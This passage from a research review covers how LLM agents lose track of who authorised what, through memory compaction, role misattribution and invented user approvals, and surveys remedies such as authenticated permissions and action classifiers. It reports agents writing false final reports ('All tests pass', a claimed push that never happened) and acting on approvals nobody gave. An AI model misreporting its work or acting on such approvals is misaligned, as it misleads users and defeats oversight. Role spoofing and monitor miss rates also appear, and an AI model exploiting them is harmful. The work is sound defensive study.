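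*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) describes "authority collapse", in which an agent's memory loses the distinction between claims backed by different levels of authority. The study compares pairs of histories that contain the same claim and lead to the same task, but differ in the authority behind the claim. That difference can disappear when the memory system turns the histories into notes, and the agent may then act on a claim that no one entitled to do so had endorsed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, which shows that the weakness is widespread but not how often it occurs in any one system. Storing a label for the source's authority with each note stopped the resulting unauthorised actions, so the loss of the source seems to be the cause.

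The study is about an attacker who slips in the claim. The origin of an agent's own assumption could be lost in the same way, and more easily, because nobody would be looking for an attack.

Some agents can turn such notes into instructions. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 when twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents running on OpenClaw. OpenClaw puts an agent's operating instructions and its profile of the user into the record at every turn, and the agent can edit both. It also prompts the agent to save whatever is important just before compaction. An agent that misreads the user in conversation can therefore write the mistake into its own instructions.

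One agent in the study did ask before taking a drastic step, but it asked a researcher who was not its owner. The researcher wanted an email deleted, and the agent had no tool for that, so it offered to reset its whole email account. The researcher agreed, then agreed again when the agent double-checked. The agent went ahead and lost access to its mail.

### Final reports

Most users learn what an agent did from the report it writes at the end. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, these reports mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. A model given only the report scored 0.20 at reconstructing the kinds of action the agent took, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

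Much of this is because the reports are short. A typical session had 59 actions and its report made four claims, each of which could match at most one action, so the report could cover no more than 7% of them. Readers also don't want to hear about every file an agent opened. False claims are a bigger problem than these omissions. In one session the agent wrote "All tests pass" after only searching through the test files. In another it said it had pushed its changes to the shared server, but the log contains no push.

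The study does not establish how common such claims are. The researchers had a model check the claims against the logs, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. They found support for 36% of those claims, while the model had found support for 67%. They dropped the measure because of this disagreement, and they had not designed the hand-checked sample to estimate an overall rate.

They could measure whether a report resembled the agent's original plan more than its actual work. They sorted every step into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated:

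repair = C(report, plan) − C(report, log)

C is the length of the longest series of steps that the two texts share in the same order, divided by the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but stops after the edit. If its report mentions an edit and a test run, C is 1 for the plan and 0.5 for the log, so the repair index is 0.5.

The median over all sessions was zero. Reports matched the log when the agent had kept to its plan, but the further the work had departed from the plan, the more the report shifted from the log towards the plan (a correlation of 0.55). Both quantities are calculated using the log, which may itself produce some of the correlation, although the correlation remained when the researchers controlled for text length. The measure is also coarse, with four claims per report and six types of step, and it doesn't show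 that the agents meant to mislead anyone.

Why a report is wrong makes little difference in the next session. An agent that picks up the work from a report listing an abandoned step as done will build on that step. A user who reads "pushed" and answers, "Great, then delete the local copy," is also relying on a step that was never finished.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected 339 false or unsupported claims of this sort. One agent reported that it had repaired a database's set-up, but its code discarded every command that would have created the tables. All the claims come from sessions where a user objected and the agent then admitted the mistake, so they show what kinds of error occur but leave out any that nobody caught. Most trouble of this kind is probably less dramatic. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) studied 20,574 sessions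 and, according to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary, found that conflicts between developers and agents mostly wasted effort and reduced trust rather than causing damage. But in most of the visibly resolved cases, the user had to step in.

### When an agent's own words do not bind it

Agents often depart from their plans, so models don't always follow their own earlier text. In the same coding sessions, agents skipped an average of 27.7% of the steps they had announced. Skipping steps made no difference to whether the developer later changed the code, so many of the departures were probably sensible.

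Agents can also go back on a decision to stop. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, gave Codex and Claude Code 60 small programs that needed little or no improvement. A simulated user asked them ten times in a row to refactor the code (tidy its structure without changing what it does) and never said what was wrong with it. Across five models, the agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns.

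When an agent wrote that no more changes were needed, it sometimes edited the code in the same turn. This happened in 4.0% of such turns for GPT-5.5 on short algorithms and in 71.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 on students' Java projects. These figures are uncertain because the researchers identified the turns with a keyword search. An agent that made a last edit and then wrote "the code is already well-refactored" could match the search without contradicting itself. When the researchers tested the search, they counted hits in turns with edits as false alarms, but their measure of contradiction counts the same hits as evidence. The published precision of 0.72 implies about 167 such hits out of 597, and the numbers alone aren't enough to separate contradictions from false alarms.

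The editing after a first stop doesn't depend on keywords. On the short algorithms, Opus 4.8 first left the code unchanged after about three turns, earlier than any other model. Between then and the tenth turn, it added, removed or changed nearly seven times as many lines as the original program contained, even though its judgement that the work was done was still in the record.

This finding limits how far anchoring on own text can explain what agents do, but it doesn't contradict the conversation experiments. Jiang and colleagues' simulated user was a separate program that asked for more work at every turn, and a model should rank the user's request above its own opinion. An agent working alone for hundreds of steps gets no such requests, so it may never be prompted to correct its own wrong assumption. If a vague "keep going" from the user is enough to overturn a sound decision to stop,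 a message that the agent wrote itself and mistook for the user's might do the same.

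## Trials of remedies: removing, rebuilding and relabelling the record

If a model's own text causes these errors, changing that text should reduce them, so a trial of a remedy also tests the explanation. When Huang and colleagues omitted the model's earlier replies, models recovered part of the accuracy they lose in split conversations, but the omission also removed text they needed. Later trials looked for ways to keep the useful text or to make models rely less on the rest.

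### Adding a correction or removing the text

The simplest remedy keeps the record and adds a correction. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) compared this with removing or replacing the record in 14 combinations of model and dataset, after a user had pressed the model to accept something false. An instruction to start afresh and a retraction by the user each restored the model's normal answers in only 2 of the 14. Asking the model to check itself worked in 3. Deleting or truncating the history worked in all 14, and replacing it with a neutral summary worked in 11.

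In this experiment the false statements came from the user, so it doesn't show how much models trust their own text. But it suggests that a user who discovers an invented approval should not rely on writing "I never said that", because the approval stays in the record.

### Rebuilding the request from the user's messages

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tests a method called AC3, in which the harness runs a second model, the analyser, before each reply. The analyser works in three steps:

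1. It reads only the system and user messages and writes out what the user has asked for so far.
2. It reads the whole conversation and notes where the assistant's work fits that request and where it doesn't.
3. It edits the record. In the version called Augment, it adds its analysis and deletes nothing. In the version called Reset, it replaces the conversation with the written-out request and the earlier work it judged correct, followed by the user's latest message.

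The researchers used the split tasks from Laban and Hayashi's study. In most tests, they took finished conversations and had the model write only the last answer again, so every method started from the same mistakes. On hard Python problems, GPT-5-mini scored 15.8% with the full record and 64.4% with a version of Reset that limits how often it acts. Without any of its earlier replies, it scored 73.7%. AC3 therefore closed most of the gap between the full record and omission:

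(64.4 − 15.8) / (73.7 − 15.8) = 48.6 / 57.9 ≈ 84%

These figures come from only 19 problems, which the researchers chose because the model usually failed them, so part of the gain may be due to chance. The tests on complete sets of problems are better evidence. On all 107 database problems, GPT-5.4-mini scored 56.1% with the full record and 75.7% with Reset. On all 100 Python problems, its score rose from 83.0% to 92.0%.

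Omitting the model's replies without any analysis raised the database score to 69.2%, which was enough for 13.1 of the 19.6 points. The written-out request probably accounts for much of the rest, since Reset also did better than a single message containing all the user's pieces (63.6%).

The maths results are weak evidence about the cause, because the analyser often solved the problem for the model. In a larger test with three other models, 47% of the analyses of maths problems already contained the answer, and there was no gain on problems where the analysis did not. Analyses of Python and database problems almost never contained the answer, and the gains on those problems remained.

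It is less clear whether removing the old text is necessary once the model has a good analysis. On the hard problems, Reset beat Augment by 5.3 points on Python and 16.0 on databases, but the Python lead amounts to one problem out of 19. In the larger test, Reset's average lead over Augment was 0.2 to 1.4 points. Fully restating the request may therefore help almost as much as removing the old replies, even though just telling the model to start again does not.

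GPT-5-mini judged its own answers to real conversations from WildChat, and in 83.8% of comparisons it preferred those written after a limited Reset to those written with the full record. That preference depends on the judge, since in one check three other models judged the same answers and preferred plain omission to Reset.

### A reviewer that adopts the errors

The analyser sees none of the assistant's messages in its first step, and the researchers tested what happens when it does. They used Augment for this test:

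| What the model received | Maths | Python | Databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record, no analysis | 60% | 16% | 4% |
| Analysis of the request from user messages only | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| Analysis of the request from the whole conversation | 40% | 11% | 8% |

On maths and Python, a review made with access to the assistant's work led to worse results than no review. Each figure comes from one run on 19 to 25 problems, but all three changes are large and in the same direction. Telling the analyser to use only what the user had stated did not eliminate the gap.

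This is probably because the assistant's misreading gets into the written-out request, so the second step compares the assistant's work with a request that contains the same mistake and finds that they agree. When the analyser did both steps in one pass, it scored 55% on maths, better than the two-step version that had seen everything.

An accurate summary has a similar weakness. In one test, a model condensed the conversation at each turn, with instructions to preserve its content but not to look for errors. The score on the 107 database problems was 53.3% with one call per turn and 47.7% with two, compared with 56.1% for the full record. The model did not point out a mistake by the assistant in any of 340 summaries. The two-call version used more tokens than Reset, so extra computation does not explain Reset's advantage.

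This matters for compaction, because developers usually ask for a faithful summary. If an agent has written that the user wants the typos left alone, a faithful summary will include that claim.

### Finding the harmful passages

Deleting everything would be unnecessary if only a few passages did the damage. To test this, the researchers took 111 passages that models had written in 30 split conversations. For each passage, they had the model write the final answer many times with the passage in place and many times without it. They determined whether the passage was harmful by comparing the accuracy of the two sets of answers, rather than by asking a model to judge it.

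Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 points on average. But removing any one of 16 passages raised or lowered it by at least 25 points, and chance alone would produce about nine such passages. So most passages were harmless, while a few helped or hurt a great deal. The method could detect both kinds, since removing an error that the researchers had planted raised accuracy by about 37 points, and removing a planted passage with the full request and the correct answer lowered it by about 45.

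AC3 can't pick out the harmful passages. Of the 66 passages that the researchers could track, Reset kept 5, none of them useful. It removed all 7 harmful passages, but a method that deletes nearly everything would do the same. The passages it removed were on average no more harmful than those it kept, so its gains must come from rebuilding the request.

Users know where the model has misread them, and the prototype in *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) lets them edit the conversation. A user can write "Remove the discussion about the economic impact of climate change", and a model rewrites the conversation without it. Seventeen people, most of them technology professionals, tried both the prototype and an ordinary chat. They found the editable version clearer and were less inclined to start a new conversation. Barry and Hines did not measure whether the answers became more accurate.

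Their method also carries a risk because the model rewrites the user's messages as well as its own and stores the result under the original tags. If it misunderstands the edit, its text replaces the user's words, and the record no longer contains the original to check against. A safer editor would only delete passages or rewrite only the assistant's messages.

### Where agents need the full record

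Agents that use tools are the hardest case for any method that removes text. The AC3 researchers used 19 telephone-support tasks from tau2-bench and ran each three times per model:

| What the agent could see | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 68.4% | 70.2% | 78.9% |
| Record rebuilt by Reset, at most three times | 57.9% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Full record plus the analysis (Augment) | 47.4% | 50.9% | 57.9% |
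| No assistant turns | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without their tool results, the agents in the last row repeated the same lookups until they ran out of steps. Reset avoided this because the analyser also noted what the tools had returned, but no version of AC3 beat the full record. The limited Reset may have fallen short by chance, since there were so few tasks. Augment did significantly worse even though it deletes nothing, so lost tool results can't be the only problem. An extra analysis at every turn can apparently harm an agent that was doing well.

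The result limits how far the conversation experiments apply to agents, because in a support call most of what the agent has learned is in the assistant's side of the conversation. A method for agents would have to keep tool results word for word and reconsider only the agent's statements about the user. The AC3 trials did not test such a method.

### Training a model to depend less on its early guesses

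Training can change how the model uses the record without changing the record itself. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Same Evidence, Different Answers* with a method they call canonical-context distillation, which uses two copies of one model. The teacher, which stays fixed, reads the complete request in a single message. The student reads the same request spread over several turns, with its own early replies in between.

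Once the user has revealed everything, the student writes its final answer. At each token, both copies give their probabilities for the next one, and training reduces the difference:

loss = average over t of KL( P_student(yₜ | conversation, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ P_teacher(yₜ | complete request, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Here y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens the student has written so far in its answer. Suppose the student has told Jay that his 60 snowballs will take three hours, and is then told that some melt. If its final answer begins "It will take", the student may favour "3" because that number is already in the conversation. The teacher, whose input leaves out that guess, favours "5". Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

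This resembles the procedure Ortega and colleagues proposed against self-delusion, in which an expert who knows the hidden wish corrects the learner's own attempts. Here the teacher knows no more than the student does by the last turn, so it can correct the student's reliance on old guesses but can't supply missing information about what the user wants.

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 6,000 split maths conversations. Its accuracy on split maths problems rose from 65.9% to 82.5%, while its accuracy on complete problems stayed at 90.2%. On five other kinds of task not included in the training, its average score for split requests rose from 36.9 to 49.8. Much of this wider gain does not depend on the new method, because ordinary training on correct final answers from the same conversations raised the average to 46.1, though it did not improve maths. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained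 only 1.7 points on split maths, but more on the other tasks.

In one test of anchoring, the researchers gave the models complete maths problems and inserted a wrong solution on the assistant's side of the conversation. The original model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, while the trained model still scored 89.3%. When they inserted the same wrong number as a hint from the user, the original scored 63.1% and the trained model 88.3%. The two insertions had different formats, so the figures don't show that the original model gave more weight to the assistant's text than to the user's.

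A model is right to ignore a user's wrong answer to a maths problem because it can work out the answer itself, but it can't work out a user's preferences that way. Lin and colleagues did not test whether the same training also teaches a model to discount what users say about their wishes, which would be harmful. They did check whether the trained model could still use necessary information from the assistant's side, and its accuracy stayed at 82.5%.

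The method addresses a model's anchoring on its own text. It trains the model only on the answer it gives after the last piece of the request, so the model does not learn to ask before guessing. It also needs a complete version of each request, which exists for a benchmark but rarely for a real user who changes their mind halfway through.

### Marking roles more strongly

Misattribution calls for a different kind of training, since the model has to notice who wrote a passage before it can weigh it properly. An ordinary role tag appears once, at the start of a message, and a long message may continue for thousands of tokens after it. Panickssery and Ackerman (2025), in *Role embeddings: making authorship more salient to LLMs*, proposed marking every token instead. A model starts by turning each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and they added another list that depends on the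 role:

input = embedding of the token + embedding of its position + embedding of its role

In a stronger variant, they added the role again at several later layers. *ASIDE* (2025) tests a related design that gives instructions and data different embeddings. After ordinary fine-tuning, without any training on attacks, the models followed fewer malicious instructions hidden in data.

Dividing text into instructions and data leaves no clear place for the agent's own messages, because "Please deploy" in an assistant message is neither an instruction from the user nor outside data. A separate embedding for each role would fit this problem better, if training taught the model to use them.

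Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that the studies of role embeddings and similar designs did not test text containing imitation role markers. They found that models judge who wrote a passage from its content, such as a user's typical style, and from its structure, meaning anything that looks like the start of a message. Neither cue is reliable. A model could use only the genuine special tokens, which would give the right answer every time, but training rarely forces it to, because all three methods work on normal conversations.

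Edelman and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with training. When they asked Qwen3.5-27B which role a passage came from, misleading style and imitation markers easily fooled it. Training against misleading style worked very well on new examples of it, but accuracy on imitation markers reached only 36.2%, and imitations of the model's own format still fooled it. Training against imitation markers did not help with misleading style. In a very small model built for the purpose, training against misleading style made imitation markers more effective, because the model switched from one unreliable cue to the other.

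Both cues occur in the users' reports. The phrase "leave them, please deploy" sounds like a user, and the messages in Young's monitoring loops began with "Human:". A model trained to ignore only one of these cues could still follow the other. This is an inference, since Edelman and colleagues tested text that arrived through tools, not text the model had written itself.

Other results suggest changing the style instead of the tag. Ye and colleagues took text that imitated a model's private reasoning and reworded it to remove the typical style while keeping the argument. Models then acted on it in 10% of cases, down from 61%. A harness could in principle reword an agent's sentences that sound like the user before storing them, for example as "the agent suggested deploying". That would change both the style and the apparent speaker, but it would also put another model's paraphrase into the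 record.

A developer could also leave the model unchanged and monitor it for role confusion. The harness records the true role of every message, and a role probe estimates which role the model attributes to it, so a mismatch is a warning. Edelman and colleagues trained probes on conversations filled with random tokens, which have roles but no style, and the probes separated clean conversations from successful impersonations almost perfectly. The same check could flag an assistant message that the model attributes to the user. Only the provider could run it on a closed model.

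### What a harness can do

A harness controls what enters the record and which actions go ahead, so it can limit the damage even if the model stays confused.

| Safeguard | Route it addresses | Evidence from published trials |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model when it begins a user turn | Misattribution | No known trial |
| Neutralise role markers in generated text | Misattribution | Models confuse imitation markers with real ones, but no known trial of this safeguard on the model's own text |
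| Label automatic messages as automatic | Mislabelling by the harness | Fixes in released software, without published figures |
| Check actions against the user's messages, without the agent's explanations | Misattribution, and some actions that result from anchoring | Tested on 52 real unauthorised actions |
| Accept permission only from authenticated user input | Misattribution and mislabelling by the harness | Tested against attackers, but not on approvals the model invented |

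The most direct safeguard against self-written user turns is for the harness to stop generation when the model outputs a user tag, or a label such as "Human:" at the start of a line. This should have caught the messages in Young's loops, but it would miss "Yes, please commit" in the CLAUDE.md session, which the agent wrote without any label. A harness could also hold back automatic notices while the agent is waiting for the user to answer a question. In both March sessions, such a notice gave the agent a turn, which it used to answer its own question. Holding back notices would make background work wait for the user too.

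Special tokens already offer some protection against copied markers, because the software normally converts the text of a tag in a message into ordinary tokens instead of the real tag. But Edelman and colleagues found that models often treat the imitation as genuine, so the harness would also have to alter or remove such text before storing it. This would suit cases like the one in Cursor, where the model had copied the program's tags into its own output.

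Correct labels depend on the harness tracking where each message came from. Anthropic's fixes for scheduled tasks and background notices used this information. Anthropic (2026) made another such fix on 9 November, for cloud sessions of its Cowork product. In those sessions, a hook (a script that runs automatically at set points) can no longer replace the user's answer to a question, so Claude reads the original.

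Compaction remains a large gap. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and in Codex with local compaction. In every one, the harness put the model's summary into the record as a user message. Eight other harnesses are written to do the same. A summary may contain the agent's assumptions and the contents of web pages, and all of it then carries the user's tag.

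Subagents have a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a subagent receives the main agent's instruction as a user message, so any task it gets looks authorised. Claude Code checks the instruction before handing it over, while it is still recognisable as the main agent's choice.

### Permission the model cannot write

Fei and colleagues show why reading the text more carefully is not enough once its origin is lost. Let p_user be the probability that a checker accepts an approval the user wrote, and p_other the probability that it accepts one from somebody else. If the checker sees only text, then:

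p_user − p_other ≤ TV

TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. If a checker accepts 95% of genuine approvals, and TV is 0.1 because the false ones sound very similar, it must also accept at least 85% of the false ones. Fei and colleagues had attackers in mind, but the proof doesn't depend on who wrote the false text or why. An invented "Yes, please commit" can be word for word what the user would have typed, in which case no summary or detector can tell the two apart from the text alone.

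Their remedy gives the agent and the permission system different inputs. When the user sends a message, the harness attaches a code that neither the model nor an outside attacker can produce, because computing it requires a secret key. At compaction, the harness copies the user's messages word for word and keeps a protected record of their order and number, so that an old "yes" can't pass as a new one and a later "cancel that" can't disappear unnoticed. The agent still reads the compaction summary, but the permission system reads only the authenticated messages and grants nothing if one is missing, altered or out of place.

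In tests with a banking agent, the user named a payee and a notice in the data gave a different account. The permission system allowed payments to the wrong account in 91% or 59% of cases when it worked from the summary, depending on which model wrote the rules, and in none when it worked from the user's own words. In 40 attacked sessions with the full remedy, no unauthorised action went through.

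The remedy should work equally well against approvals that the agent invents, because those have no valid code either. But it does not correct the agent's beliefs, so an agent that has misread a vague request can still do the wrong thing within the permission it really has.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a simpler version of the same separation. A second model, the classifier, reviews risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. When Anthropic tried including them, the classifier got worse at recognising actions the user had not authorised. This matches the AC3 result on reviewers, but in a working product and on a different kind of task. A classifier given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

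In the typo session, such a classifier would not have received "please deploy" if the line had the assistant's tag, and its standard rules block production deployments that the user hasn't authorised. If the harness had stored the line under the user's tag, the classifier would have treated it as the user's consent. The classifier therefore guards against misattribution by the agent only when the labels are correct.

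The classifier let through about nine (17%) of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but read too much into something the user had actually said. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" is asking for a proposed change to be tidied, and hasn't mentioned overwriting the project's shared history. Hiding the agent's text also has a drawback, because a reviewer who can't see the agent's question can tell little from a user's plain "yes".

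Asking the user directly avoids that problem only if the user reads the question. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But the result is consistent with Anthropic's usage data, which show that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they seem to pay attention when an agent asks a few larger questions about what they want.
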